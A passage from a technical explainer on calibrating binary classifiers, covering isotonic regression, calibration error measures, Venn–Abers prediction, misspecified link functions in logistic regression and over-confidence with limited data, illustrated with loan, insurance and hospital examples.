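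We don't expect real scores to behave like the second case, but a guarantee without assumptions has to cover it. Isotonic regression handles both cases because it gives a whole block of scores the same value, and the frequency within a large block is close to one half in both. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved more generally that a method that returns one-to-one maps cannot guarantee that ECE goes to zero, even with unlimited data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved a version for finite samples, in which any method with a useful ECE guarantee for all populations must usually return a map that is flat over most of its range, with at most about n² distinct values.

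Limited data also makes the ECE of an existing classifier hard to measure. The usual estimate groups predictions into bins, as in a reliability diagram, and averages the absolute gaps between mean prediction and observed frequency. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows gaps by chance, which bias the estimate upward. For predictions near 0.5, the average gap is about 0.08 with 25 examples per bin and 0.04 with 100. Larger bins reduce this bias, but errors of opposite sign can then cancel within a bin and hide real miscalibration.

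Small changes to the predictions can also change ECE a lot. Suppose 75% of patients are sick and a model gives everyone 0.75, so the ECE is 0. If the model instead gives 0.74 to the sick and 0.76 to the healthy, the ECE rises to 0.385. Distance from calibration, a proposed alternative, measures how far the predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. It is at most 0.01 here and can be estimated reliably from data. But a doctor who treats patients at 0.75 or above would treat all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, so predictions with a small distance from calibration can still lead to bad decisions.

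Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues propose a compromise, the Cutoff Calibration Error. Each interval of predicted probabilities has an average of y − p over all inputs, where inputs with predictions outside the interval count as zero. The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest absolute value of these averages. In the patient example it is 0.195, from the interval that contains only 0.74, so it detects the problem. In the loan example with scattered outcomes it is close to 0, because defaults and repayments balance out over any interval that contains a sizable share of the loans.

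Cutoff Calibration Error is never larger than ECE, but it guarantees less. If a bank refuses every applicant above some threshold, no non-decreasing change to the predictions can lower its average loss by more than twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. A small ECE also limits the gain from changes that reorder applicants. However, Cutoff Calibration Error takes far less data to estimate. An estimate from n examples has an error of order n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times the data. The Cutoff Calibration Error of isotonic regression has a bound of the same order. At 95% confidence this bound is about 35/√n, or 0.035 for a million examples. For 1,000 examples it exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

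Platt scaling can fail even this weaker test. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) where the best-fitting sigmoid stays miscalibrated even with infinite data, because its shape is wrong.

A practitioner can also judge how far to trust a fitted map by drawing a confidence band around it. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues compute an interval for the frequency of positives in every run of neighbouring examples. If frequencies never fall as the score rises, the upper limit for a run also applies to every lower score, and the lower limit to every higher one. Combining these limits gives a band that contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability. They find that the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow. It is narrower where the true frequency is near 0 or 1, which suits applications such as predicting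 low birth weight, their example.

### Weak signals

Insurance is a hard case for any calibration method, because only 5% to 10% of car drivers make a claim in a year and their characteristics explain little of who does. Wüthrich and Ziegel studied what isotonic regression does when the noise is large compared with the differences it has to detect. They assumed that each label is a true mean plus noise, with the means in the correct order, and proved that the expected number of blocks falls as the noise grows. In a simulation with 100 examples, the fit had 46 blocks at a noise level of 2 and 13 at a noise level of 20. (These labels were continuous, so the limit for 0/1 labels does not apply.)

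They see the small number of prices as a benefit because an insurer can inspect them one by one. A neural network for the motorcycle claims can give a different price to each of 656 combinations of characteristics, while the recalibrated version has only 22 prices. The drawback is that customers within a block pay the same price even if their true risks differ. When signals are weak, the data are not enough to determine which of these customers should pay more, although the original model may still rank many of them correctly.

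### Variants that change the fit

Venn–Abers prediction replaces the single fitted value with two. It adds the new example to the calibration set with label 0, runs isotonic regression, and records the fitted value p₀ at the new example's score. It then repeats this with label 1 to get p₁. When a new loan with a score of 0 is added to the ten loans, label 0 creates a block with labels 1, 0, 0, 0 and gives p₀ = 1/4. Label 1 creates a block with labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and gives p₁ = 3/4. The interval between them is wide because ten loans provide little information about that score.

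The method works because one of the two labels is the true one. With that label included, the fit has zero calibration error on all eleven loans, and the new loan is equally likely to be any of them. The value for the true label is therefore perfectly calibrated, on average over calibration sets. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel describe the output as a set guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction, though the guarantee does not identify which member is calibrated. They extend the idea to intervals for non-binary labels.

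Many applications need a single number, and a common choice is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). At a score of 0 this gives 1/2. At a score of −4, below the scores of all ten loans, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1/3, so the formula gives 1/4, whereas plain isotonic regression gives 0. The pair's guarantee does not hold for the single number, but the single number keeps log loss finite.

Centered isotonic regression addresses the flat stretches by placing each block's mean at the block's average score and joining these points with straight lines. For the ten loans, the points are (−2.25, 0), (−1, 1/3), (1, 2/3) and (2.25, 1). The loans at −1.5 and −0.5, which both get 1/3 in the ordinary fit, now get 0.20 and 0.42. This restores the ranking inside the blocks but assumes that the true frequency rises smoothly through them. The ends still get exactly 0 and 1. The new map is one-to-one between the ends, so it loses the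 ECE guarantee that comes from flat stretches.

Near-isotonic regression relaxes the requirement that the fit never decreases. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² + λ Σ max(gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁, 0)

where the second sum adds up all the drops from one example to the next. With λ = 0, each example keeps its own label, and with a large λ the result is ordinary isotonic regression. In the block of labels 1, 0, 0, setting λ = 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and any λ of at least 4/3 gives 1/3 for all three. A moderate λ suits a classifier whose ranking is slightly wrong, because a drop with strong support in the data survives. The price is a setting that somebody has to choose, usually by testing several values on held-out data, and a small λ overfits badly.

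### Reused training data

All the rates above assume that the classifier never saw the calibration set. Reusing the training data breaks this assumption, and the resulting calibration error depends on how much the classifier has overfitted. Gatti (2026) measured this error in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, using 500,000 synthetic Swiss motor insurance policies with known true claim frequencies. The labels were claim counts, but calibration still means that the average label among policies with a given prediction should match that prediction.

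Gatti trained six models on either 60% or 80% of the policies, then fitted isotonic regression on the same training policies. The six included two neural networks and two boosted-tree models, and in each pair only one stopped training early to avoid overfitting. To test calibration, he used extra data to find where each model's predictions seemed too high or too low, then checked on untouched policies whether the errors were real. He repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets, where a perfectly calibrated model should fail about five times.

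| Failed tests out of 100 | 60%, before | 60%, after | 80%, before | 80%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 100 | 46 | 100 | 26 |
| Generalised additive model | 100 | 32 | 100 | 9 |
| Neural network, stopped early | 100 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Neural network, overfitted | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Boosted trees, stopped early | 100 | 96 | 80 | 54 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

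Recalibration came close to restoring calibration for the additive model trained on 80% of the data, but did almost nothing for the overfitted models. On the original dataset, 3 of the 12 recalibrated fits passed the test, up from none before. For the overfitted trees, the average test statistic rose after recalibration, from 11.4 to 15.4 in the 60% case, so the violation became easier to detect. Those trees had ranked the training policies partly by their random claims. Isotonic regression kept that ranking and gave the top-ranked policies high frequencies that did not hold for new policies.

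With 50,000 or 100,000 test policies, a test can fail even when the error is small. Fitting the ranking and the isotonic step on the same data can also be harmless. Wüthrich and Ziegel describe work by Henzi and colleagues that found no relevant difference in predictive performance between doing this and fitting them on separate halves. A model with few parameters has little capacity to memorise its training labels.

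Cross-fitting, the rotation scheme described earlier for scarce data, lets the bank calibrate on every loan without using scores from a model trained on that loan. If the bank splits 1,000 loans into five parts, it can pool the scores and fit one map to all 1,000 instead of a held-out 200, which cuts the error by about 40% at the n^(−1/3) rate. However, the scores come from five slightly different models, and the map is then applied to a sixth, retrained on all the loans. Alternatively, the bank can keep the five models, fit a separate map for each, and average the five probabilities. Each map then rests on only 200 loans, but averaging smooths the steps, and the result is 0 only if all five maps give 0.

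### Calibration data from another population

A calibration map reflects the population that supplied its labels. In the earlier example, where defaulters made up 10% of applicants instead of half, the true default rate in the block with a fitted value of 2/3 was about 18%. The squared calibration error in that block is 0.235, and predicting the new base rate of 10% for everyone in it would give a much smaller error. If the bank knows the new rate, it can correct the map without new labels by multiplying the fitted odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, here 1/9.

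Other shifts have no such formula. In the first example, half the patients who shared a score had a true probability of 0.6 and half had 0.9, so recalibration gave them all 0.75. At a hospital where 80% of the patients with that score come from the lower-risk group, the correct value is 0.66. The map is wrong there, even though no patient's risk has changed, because its value depended on the mix of groups. If a score has no grouping loss, a change in the mix of patients leaves the map correct.

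A difference in how people produce the labels has the same effect. Ushio and colleagues give a measured example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The people who collected the images searched for each class by name, so the original labels date from before the images were shrunk. For a later dataset, about 50 people labelled each shrunken image, and they disagreed more often. Ushio and colleagues used the shares of votes as probabilities to estimate the lowest achievable error on the original labels. The estimate was higher than the 0.05% error an existing classifier had already reached, which is impossible if the votes describe the same labels. A calibration map fitted to the votes would therefore be too cautious for the original task. When they recalibrated the vote shares against the original labels, the estimate became much more plausible.

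## What a wrong link function does to a fitted classifier

The errors in the previous section come from the calibration data, but a wrong link function causes an error in the classifier itself, which more data does not remove. Logistic regression fits a sigmoid even when the true probability follows a curve of another shape, and the sigmoid it fits depends on the loss it minimises.

### Why the sigmoid goes with log loss

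A computer fits the weights by gradient descent or a similar method, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of each step depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the score s. For a sigmoid f and a label y, the derivatives are

log loss: f(s) − y

squared error: 2(f(s) − y) × f(s)(1 − f(s))

The extra factor f(s)(1 − f(s)) is close to 0 when the model is very confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model with one weight w is fitted to two past loans. The first has a feature value of 10 and was repaid, and the second has a value of 1 and defaulted. The lowest total squared error is about 0.32, at w = −0.2. If gradient descent starts at w = 1, the total is 1.07 and the model gives the repaid loan a default probability of 0.99995. The derivative of that loan's squared error with respect to its score is only 0.0001, so the loan has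 almost no influence on the next step. The other loan keeps increasing w, and the total never falls below 1. Under log loss, the same derivative for the repaid loan is almost exactly 1, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the single minimum at w = −0.28.

The number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of features. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that a sigmoid trained with squared error on n examples with d features can have about (n/d)^d local minima. Ten examples with two features can produce 25. Multiple minima arise only when no weights fit every example exactly, as is usual with 0/1 labels.

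They also showed how to avoid it for any increasing link. The matching loss of a link f, in the notation of Hu, Tian and Yang (2024), in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models*, is

ℓ(s, y) = ∫ (f(t) − y) dt, taken from 0 to s

The matching loss for a link function f is the integral of f(t) − y from t = 0 to the score s. Its derivative with respect to s is f(s) − y, the prediction minus the label. Since f is non-decreasing, so is the derivative, and the loss is therefore convex in s, so any local minimum is global. For the sigmoid, the loss is log(1 + e^s) − ys − log 2, which is log loss apart from the constant. For the identity link f(s) = s, which gives a linear fit, it is s²/2 − ys, which is half the squared error apart from a term that does not depend on the score.

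If an event has probability q, the expected derivative of the matching loss with respect to s is f(s) − q, which is zero when f(s) = q. So with the right link, the true weights minimise the expected loss. With a wrong link the problem is still convex, but no weights make f(s) equal the true probability everywhere.

A linear fit avoids the sigmoid, and its weights have a simple formula, but its predictions can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Menon and colleagues mention one advantage of the linear fit over logistic regression, which has trouble when some true probabilities are close to 0 or 1 because a sigmoid reaches those values only at an infinite score. Some statisticians have proposed linear regression for rare events for this reason.

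### What the fitted weights guarantee

At the minimum of the average loss, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. The score is a weighted sum, so changing the weight of feature j by a small amount changes the score by xⱼ times that amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is xⱼ(p(x) − y), and the fitted model satisfies

E[xⱼ (y − p(x))] = 0 for every feature j

For each feature, the prediction errors multiplied by the feature's value average to zero. Most models also include a constant term, which acts as a feature equal to 1 for everybody, so the average prediction equals the base rate. If a bank fits an unpenalised logistic regression on income and debt, the predicted number of defaults on the training loans equals the actual number, and the errors have no linear trend with income or debt.

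A predictor with this property is multiaccurate. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* that the minimizer of any matching loss is multiaccurate. The derivation does not use the true link, so a logistic regression is multiaccurate even if the sigmoid is the wrong link.

Calibration requires the errors to average to zero within every group of inputs that share a prediction. With ten features and a constant, multiaccuracy imposes eleven conditions, whereas calibration imposes one for each value the model outputs. A model can satisfy all eleven conditions and still predict too high at some scores and too low at others. Conversely, a model that gives every applicant the base rate is calibrated, but its errors have a linear trend with any feature that is correlated with default, so it is not multiaccurate.

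*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) treats calibration and multiaccuracy as separate requirements and calls their combination calibrated multiaccuracy. Gollakota and colleagues bound the squared error of a predictor with both properties relative to that of the best single-index model, whatever that model's link. Logistic regression provides only multiaccuracy, and their guarantee for it covers only the comparison with sigmoids. If the features have no heavy tails, its squared error is at most a logarithmic factor above that of the best sigmoid.

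### An example with one feature

Suppose a feature x is standard normal, and the true probability η(x) is 0.2 when x is below zero and 0.8 when it is above. The true link is a step function, and the score alone determines η(x), so there is no grouping loss. By symmetry the fitted intercept is zero, so logistic regression only has to fit the slope w in p(x) = f(wx).

The feature-averaging condition determines the slope w. The average of x·f(wx) must equal the average of x times the label, which is 0.6 / √(2π) = 0.239. Solving numerically gives w = 1.25. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities for positive x are as follows.

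| x | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fitted probability | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Fitted minus true | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

The fitted curve crosses 0.8 at x = 1.11. Between −1.11 and 1.11, where 73% of the inputs lie, the model is under-confident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to 0.5. It is over-confident for the other 27%. The under-confident errors are larger and more common, but they occur where x is close to 0, so the two kinds of error cancel in an average weighted by x. They do not cancel in an unweighted average. Among inputs with positive x, the average fitted probability is 0.71, although 80% of these inputs belong to the positive class.

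The excess squared error is 0.0247, all of it calibration error. Label noise adds 0.16, so the total squared error is about 0.185. Other ways of fitting a line or a sigmoid do not do much better.

| Fit | Slope | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, log loss | 1.25 | 0.0247 |
| Sigmoid, squared error | 1.96 | 0.0218 |
| Straight line, squared error | 0.24 | 0.0327 |
| Step function (the true link) | – | 0 |

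Squared error gives a steeper sigmoid because its extra factor f(s)(1 − f(s)) reduces the influence of extreme inputs. The straight line gives predictions outside [0, 1] for about 4% of inputs, and clipping them to that range lowers its error to 0.031.

The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 every decision is right, because the fitted probability is above 0.5 exactly when the true one is. If a bank refuses applicants with a default probability above 0.7, it should refuse everyone with positive x, but the model's probability reaches 0.7 only at x = 0.68. The bank would wrongly grant loans to applicants with x between 0 and 0.68, who make up a quarter of all applicants.

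### How much the estimates suffer

Statisticians have studied this error mostly through its effect on the weights. Czado and Santner (1993) examined binary regression with a misspecified link, and Menon and colleagues cite them for the result that the maximum likelihood estimates are asymptotically biased, meaning that they converge to the wrong values even with unlimited data.

However, biased weights do not always make the ranking wrong. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, let the true link be arbitrary and showed that under certain conditions, which normally distributed features satisfy, the estimated weights still equal the true weights times a common factor. If that factor is positive, the model ranks inputs correctly, and the only error is in the conversion from scores to probabilities, which a calibration map can repair.

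Economists' findings suggest that the harm from a wrong link depends on whether the model is used to estimate average effects or individual probabilities. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, found in simulations that a wrong error distribution, which amounts to a wrong link, barely changes the estimated effect of a feature on the outcome. *Parametric links for binary choice models* (2009) reports serious bias in applications that need accurate probabilities for individual cases, such as propensity score matching, which pairs treated and untreated people who had similar probabilities of receiving the treatment. Both findings are plausible because errors of opposite sign can cancel when an effect is averaged over the population, as they do in the one-feature example, but not in the probability for a single person.

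### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

A model trained with a proper loss can be miscalibrated, contrary to a common belief. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes scikit-learn's user guide, which said that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss. The paper gives a counterexample with one feature, x. Half the examples are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

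The fitted slope is about 1.45, so the prediction rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, while the true probability stays at 0.5. The model is over-confident throughout this middle region, which contains half of all inputs, except at x = 0. Outside the region it is under-confident. This is the opposite of the pattern in the step example, so a wrong link has no typical direction of error. A logistic regression with zero weights would predict 0.5 for every input and be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated fit has a lower log loss because it separates the classes better.

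Błasiok and colleagues then ask when a low loss implies calibration. For a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output lowers the expected loss. This criterion is too strict for practice because it allows functions that jump arbitrarily, so they consider only smooth changes. A smooth change replaces p by p + h(p), where h(p) never changes by more than p does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that a smooth change can achieve.

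They compare the gap with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of E[(y − p)h(p)] over functions h that are smooth in the same sense and stay between −1 and 1. This error is within a constant factor of the distance from calibration, the measure from the previous section that looks for the nearest perfectly calibrated predictions. Their main result for squared error is

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

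The proof takes a few lines. Adding h(p) to the prediction changes the expected squared error by

−2E[(y − p)h(p)] + E[h(p)²]

The first term lowers the error by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second term never lowers it, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let b be the smooth calibration error and h the function that attains it. Adding b·h(p) to p changes the squared error by −2b² + b²E[h(p)²], a reduction of at least b² because h(p)² is at most 1.

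In the step example, the best unrestricted map removes the whole excess error of 0.025. A smooth change cannot jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at a prediction of 0.5, and the best one removes about 0.013. The smooth calibration error is about 0.01, so the bounds on this gap are 0.0001 and 0.02. The bounds are wide, but a gap near zero guarantees a small smooth calibration error. A similar result holds for log loss if the smooth change is applied to the score instead of the probability.

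Logistic regression can fail by this criterion because its scores must be weighted sums of the features, and a smooth function of a weighted sum is usually not another weighted sum. Applying a simple curve to the scores of even the best logistic regression can therefore lower the loss. Decision trees do not have this restriction, because any function of a tree's output is the same tree with different values at the leaves.

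Neural networks lie in between, since a few extra layers can compute a smooth function of the output. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many recent networks are well calibrated without correction. Their heuristic argument is that if applying a simple curve to the output could still lower the loss, further training or another layer would already have lowered it. The argument requires a low loss on new data, and they attribute the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers to training that fitted small datasets perfectly, so that a low training loss no longer meant a low test loss.

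### Over-confidence with the right link

Miscalibration in a logistic regression does not prove that the link is wrong. Menon and colleagues separate misspecification from finite-sample effects, because maximum likelihood weights have a bias of order 1/n even with the right link. This bias is larger when one class is rare and more serious when the model has many features.

Bai, Mei and colleagues studied logistic regression on data generated by a logistic model in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021). The features were independent and normal, and the number of features d grew in proportion to the number of examples n. They proved that when d/n is small, the model is over-confident at every probability other than 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, every average calibration curve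 showed over-confidence, which worsened as the number of examples fell.

Their formula shows where the error comes from. Let w be the vector of true weights, ŵ the fitted one and θ the angle between them. Among inputs with fitted score s, the average true probability is

E[ f( (‖w‖ / ‖ŵ‖) cos θ · s + ‖w‖ sin θ · Z ) ]

where Z is a standard normal variable and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Estimation errors in many weights make the fitted vector too long and also turn it away from the true direction. Suppose the true vector has length 1, the fitted one has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle is 0.9. A prediction of 0.9 means a score of 2.20. The formula then averages the sigmoid over scores centred on 1.65 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the result is 0.83. Most of the fall from 0.90 comes from the smaller score. The spread adds a little, because the sigmoid flattens out above 0.5 and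 a drop in the score therefore lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it.

The same reasoning extends to other links. Bai and colleagues show that if the model uses the right link and its matching loss, a symmetric link that flattens out everywhere above 0.5 always gives over-confidence. They constructed a link that first gets steeper above 0.5, and it produced under-confidence, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

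They also tested real images, using the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training examples and 3,072 features. A logistic regression fitted to the true labels was over-confident. They then replaced the labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model's own probabilities, which made the logistic model exactly right. When they refitted it, the over-confidence was worse than before. The lack of data therefore explains the direction of the error without any misspecification.

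A penalty on large weights counteracts this by shortening the fitted vector. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) instead corrects the predictions with an estimate of the angle θ.

### Both errors at once

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, studied a case with both problems. They generated labels from a probit model, whose link is the normal cumulative distribution function, and fitted a logistic regression with almost no penalty. The two links have similar shapes, but the probit approaches 0 and 1 faster.

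They tracked the over-confidence at a prediction of 0.75 as the number of examples per feature grew. Below about 2.4 examples per feature, some set of weights separates the two classes perfectly, and the fitted weights grow without limit. The model then gives probabilities near 0 or 1 even to inputs whose true probability is close to 0.5, so the over-confidence is 0.25. With more examples per feature, the over-confidence falls quickly but levels off at about 0.0011. In the set-up of Bai and colleagues, where the links match, it goes to zero.

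The feature-averaging condition explains the remaining error. In this simulation, the true probability is Φ(z/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is a standard normal weighted sum. With unlimited data, the condition gives a logistic slope of about 0.82, so a prediction of 0.75 corresponds to z = 1.34, where the true probability is 0.749. At a prediction of 0.9, the true probability is 0.910, so the model is under-confident there, but fewer than 1% of inputs get predictions that far from 0.5.

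The slope is 0.5 on the probit scale and 0.82 on the scale of the logistic fit, a difference of more than 60%, but the probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point for nearly all inputs. With a link this close to the sigmoid, the bank's number of examples per feature is a much greater concern than the link. The step function in the earlier example is much further from a sigmoid, and the error there reaches 30 percentage points even with unlimited data.

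The bank can also double its training data to tell the two causes apart. If the over-confidence roughly halves, too little data was the cause. If it stays the same, either the link is probably wrong or the true probability does not depend on a single weighted sum.

Statistical tests on a single dataset are less reliable. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a procedure meant to identify the source of misfit in a logistic model, such as the link or a missing feature effect. In simulated checks of a model on outside data, one version of the procedure correctly identified a wrong link in 9% of datasets with 1,000 examples, 16% with 4,000 and 36% with 16,000. In another simulation, which tested the model on its own training data and used a different departure from the sigmoid, it identified the link in 66% of datasets with 1,000 examples. So a test that finds no problem with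 the link is weak evidence that the sigmoid is right, especially on a small dataset.

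## Which errors from a wrong link isotonic regression can repair

A logistic regression with the wrong link uses the wrong curve to convert scores into probabilities, and it may also fit weights that rank the inputs incorrectly. Isotonic regression can replace the curve, but it never reverses the order of the scores, so it cannot repair ranking errors caused by the weights.

### Scores in the right order

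Calibrating the score recovers the true probability η of every input if, whenever two inputs differ in η, the one with the higher η also has the higher score. Inputs with the same score then have the same η, which equals the frequency of positives among them. This frequency never falls as the score rises, so isotonic regression's restriction to non-decreasing functions doesn't exclude the correct one, and with enough calibration data the fit converges to η.

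Menon and colleagues state this result in terms of the AUC. Under their Proposition 1, if a model is calibrated and no other model has a higher AUC, its output equals η(x) for every x. Reversing or tying two inputs with different true probabilities lowers the AUC, so a model with the highest possible AUC ranks all such inputs correctly. The proposition needs the usual convention that a tie counts as half a win. The paper's formal definition counts a tie as a full win, which would give a constant prediction an AUC of 1. Predicting the base rate for every input would then be both optimal and calibrated, making the proposition false.

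With one feature and an increasing true link, isotonic regression can remove all the error caused by a wrong link. The feature and the label are positively correlated, so the fitted slope is positive, and any positive slope ranks the inputs by the feature. In the earlier example with a step from 0.2 to 0.8, isotonic regression removes the excess squared error of 0.0247 and leaves only the label noise of 0.16. It would do the same for the straight-line fit, because only the order of the predictions matters.

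Isotonic regression can repair a wrong link only if the true link is increasing. It can't do this for a hospital that predicts deaths from body temperature alone, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, and no non-decreasing function of temperature can describe that.

### Several features and the shape of their distribution

With several features, the order of the scores depends on the ratios between the weights. The theorem by Li and Duan gives conditions under which a wrong link leaves these ratios intact. Let t be the true weighted sum of the features, so that the label depends on the features only through t. There are three conditions:

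1. The loss is convex in the score.
2. The expected loss has a proper minimum, so the weights do not run off to infinity.
3. For every other weighted sum of the features, its average among inputs with the same t is a linear function of t.

The theorem follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Let s(x) = a + b·x be any candidate score, where b·x is the sum of the features weighted by b. Replacing the score with its average among inputs with the same t cannot raise the expected loss, because the label gives no further information about the features once t is known. By the third condition, this average is a′ + d·t for some constants a′ and d. So for any set of weights, some multiple of the true weights does at least as well, and if the minimum is unique, the fitted weights are such a multiple.

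If the true link is increasing, the multiplier d is positive, so the fitted model ranks inputs correctly and isotonic regression can correct its probabilities. The multiplier is positive because, at the minimum, the fitted probabilities must have the same covariance with t as the labels do. That covariance is positive, and a negative d would make it negative. The theorem covers ordinary logistic regression but not a sigmoid trained with squared error, because that loss is not convex in the score.

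Any elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density is constant on ellipses around its centre, satisfies the third condition, and the normal distribution is an example. Suppose a bank has ten independent standard normal features, and the default probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when a weighted sum of them crosses zero. If the true weight vector has length 1, logistic regression with unlimited data gives 1.25 times the true weights, where 1.25 is the slope from the one-feature example. A calibration map then removes all the excess error.

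Real features are often not elliptical. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* notes that the condition generally fails when a model includes yes/no features, interactions or nonlinear terms. A bank's model usually has some of these, such as whether an applicant owns a home. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) studies the special case where the assumed link is a straight line.

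The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, estimation errors change the direction of the fitted weights even if the link is right, and calibration cannot correct that direction. In the earlier over-confidence example, a calibration map would correct the prediction of 0.90 to 0.83, but the true probabilities of the inputs that received this prediction would still have a standard deviation of about 0.06.

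### A wrong link that changes the order

The third condition fails in the following example, which has two features whose sum is t. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.3t, clipped to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The inputs are (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 0.13) and their negatives, all equally common. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives the first feature a weight of 0.156 and the second a weight of 1.20, although the true weights are equal.

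These weights follow from the condition that each feature's value times the prediction error must average to zero. Only the inputs (0, 0.13) and (0, −0.13) have a non-zero second feature, so the model fits their probabilities exactly. The inputs with a first feature of 1 and 10 have the same true probability, 0.8, but a sigmoid cannot be flat between them. The error at 10 counts ten times as much as the error at 1, so the fitted model has an error of 0.026 at 10 and 0.261 at 1.

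| Input | True probability | Score | Logistic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.1558 | 0.539 | 0.670 |
| (0, 0.13) | 0.539 | 0.1563 | 0.539 | 0.670 |
| (10, 0) | 0.800 | 1.558 | 0.826 | 0.800 |

The negative inputs mirror these values, with each probability subtracted from 1. The input (0, 0.13) has a slightly higher score than (1, 0), although its true probability is much lower, so isotonic regression has to pool the two at their average probability, 0.67. The excess squared error falls from 0.023 to 0.011 and cannot fall further, even with unlimited calibration data.

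The result is perfectly calibrated, because 67% of the inputs with a prediction of 0.67 are positive. But if the inputs were loan applicants and a bank refused everyone with a predicted default probability above 0.7, it would lend to the applicants at (1, 0), 80% of whom default.

This remaining error can come from pooling or from grouping loss, and a small change in the example's second feature can switch the cause. When that feature is 0.13, the two scores differ but are in the wrong order. A map that was allowed to decrease could remove all the error by sending 0.1558 to 0.8 and 0.1563 to 0.539, so the cause is pooling. When the feature is about 0.1296, the two scores are equal, and the remaining error is grouping loss in the original score. At 0.129, the scores are in the right order and isotonic regression removes all the error.

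The ranking in this example is therefore sensitive to the training sample. With 10,000 training examples, the fitted scores would be in the right order in about half of all training sets. Larger values of the second feature give a more robust example. With (0, 0.5), the true probability is 0.65 and the score is 0.62, four times the score of (1, 0). Isotonic regression pools 0.8 with 0.65 and reduces the excess error from 0.023 to 0.004. A larger share of the excess error is therefore repairable, but the ranking stays wrong in any large training set.

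With continuous features, a tilted score usually has both problems. Inputs with the same score have different values of t and therefore different true probabilities, which causes grouping loss. If the average true probability also falls over some range as the score rises, isotonic regression pools the scores in that range.

### Detecting an error that calibration hides

A reliability diagram cannot show the error that remains after recalibration, because the recalibrated predictions match the observed frequencies. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated documents, where they knew the true probability of each document's topic. A logistic regression on the words was almost calibrated, yet its predictions were on average far from the true probabilities.

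They also proved that, in general, labels alone are not enough to determine whether predictions equal η. Suppose there are n validation examples and each possible input has a probability below 1/(10n²) of being drawn, so repeats are very unlikely. Then no test can reliably distinguish predictions that equal η from predictions with a large average error, for the same reason as in the earlier example of loans with scattered outcomes.

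A test can still look for particular patterns. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* splits the misfit of a risk model into four parts:

- an overall risk that is too high or too low
- risks that are too extreme or too modest
- a curved relation between score and risk
- misfit among patients who share a score

A function of the score can repair the first three parts but not the last. The procedure detects the last part by checking whether the prediction errors are related to squares, cubes, products or smooth curves of the individual features. In simulations with 1,000 new patients, it detected errors of this kind in 96% to 100% of datasets. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check that groups patients by predicted risk, detected them in only 46% to 58%, so a model can pass that test and still need rebuilding.

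The paper applied the procedure to 8,873 seriously ill patients in five American hospitals, 26% of whom died there. One logistic model used ten features, such as age, heart rate and sodium level, each with a linear effect. On held-out patients, the test found both a curved relation between score and outcome and misfit among patients with the same score. A second model replaced the seven physiological measurements with smooth curves. For this model, the test found the curved relation (p = 0.005) but not misfit within scores, although the evidence for misfit was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.079). A flexible recalibration such as isotonic regression is the right repair for the second model, whereas the first needs new terms.

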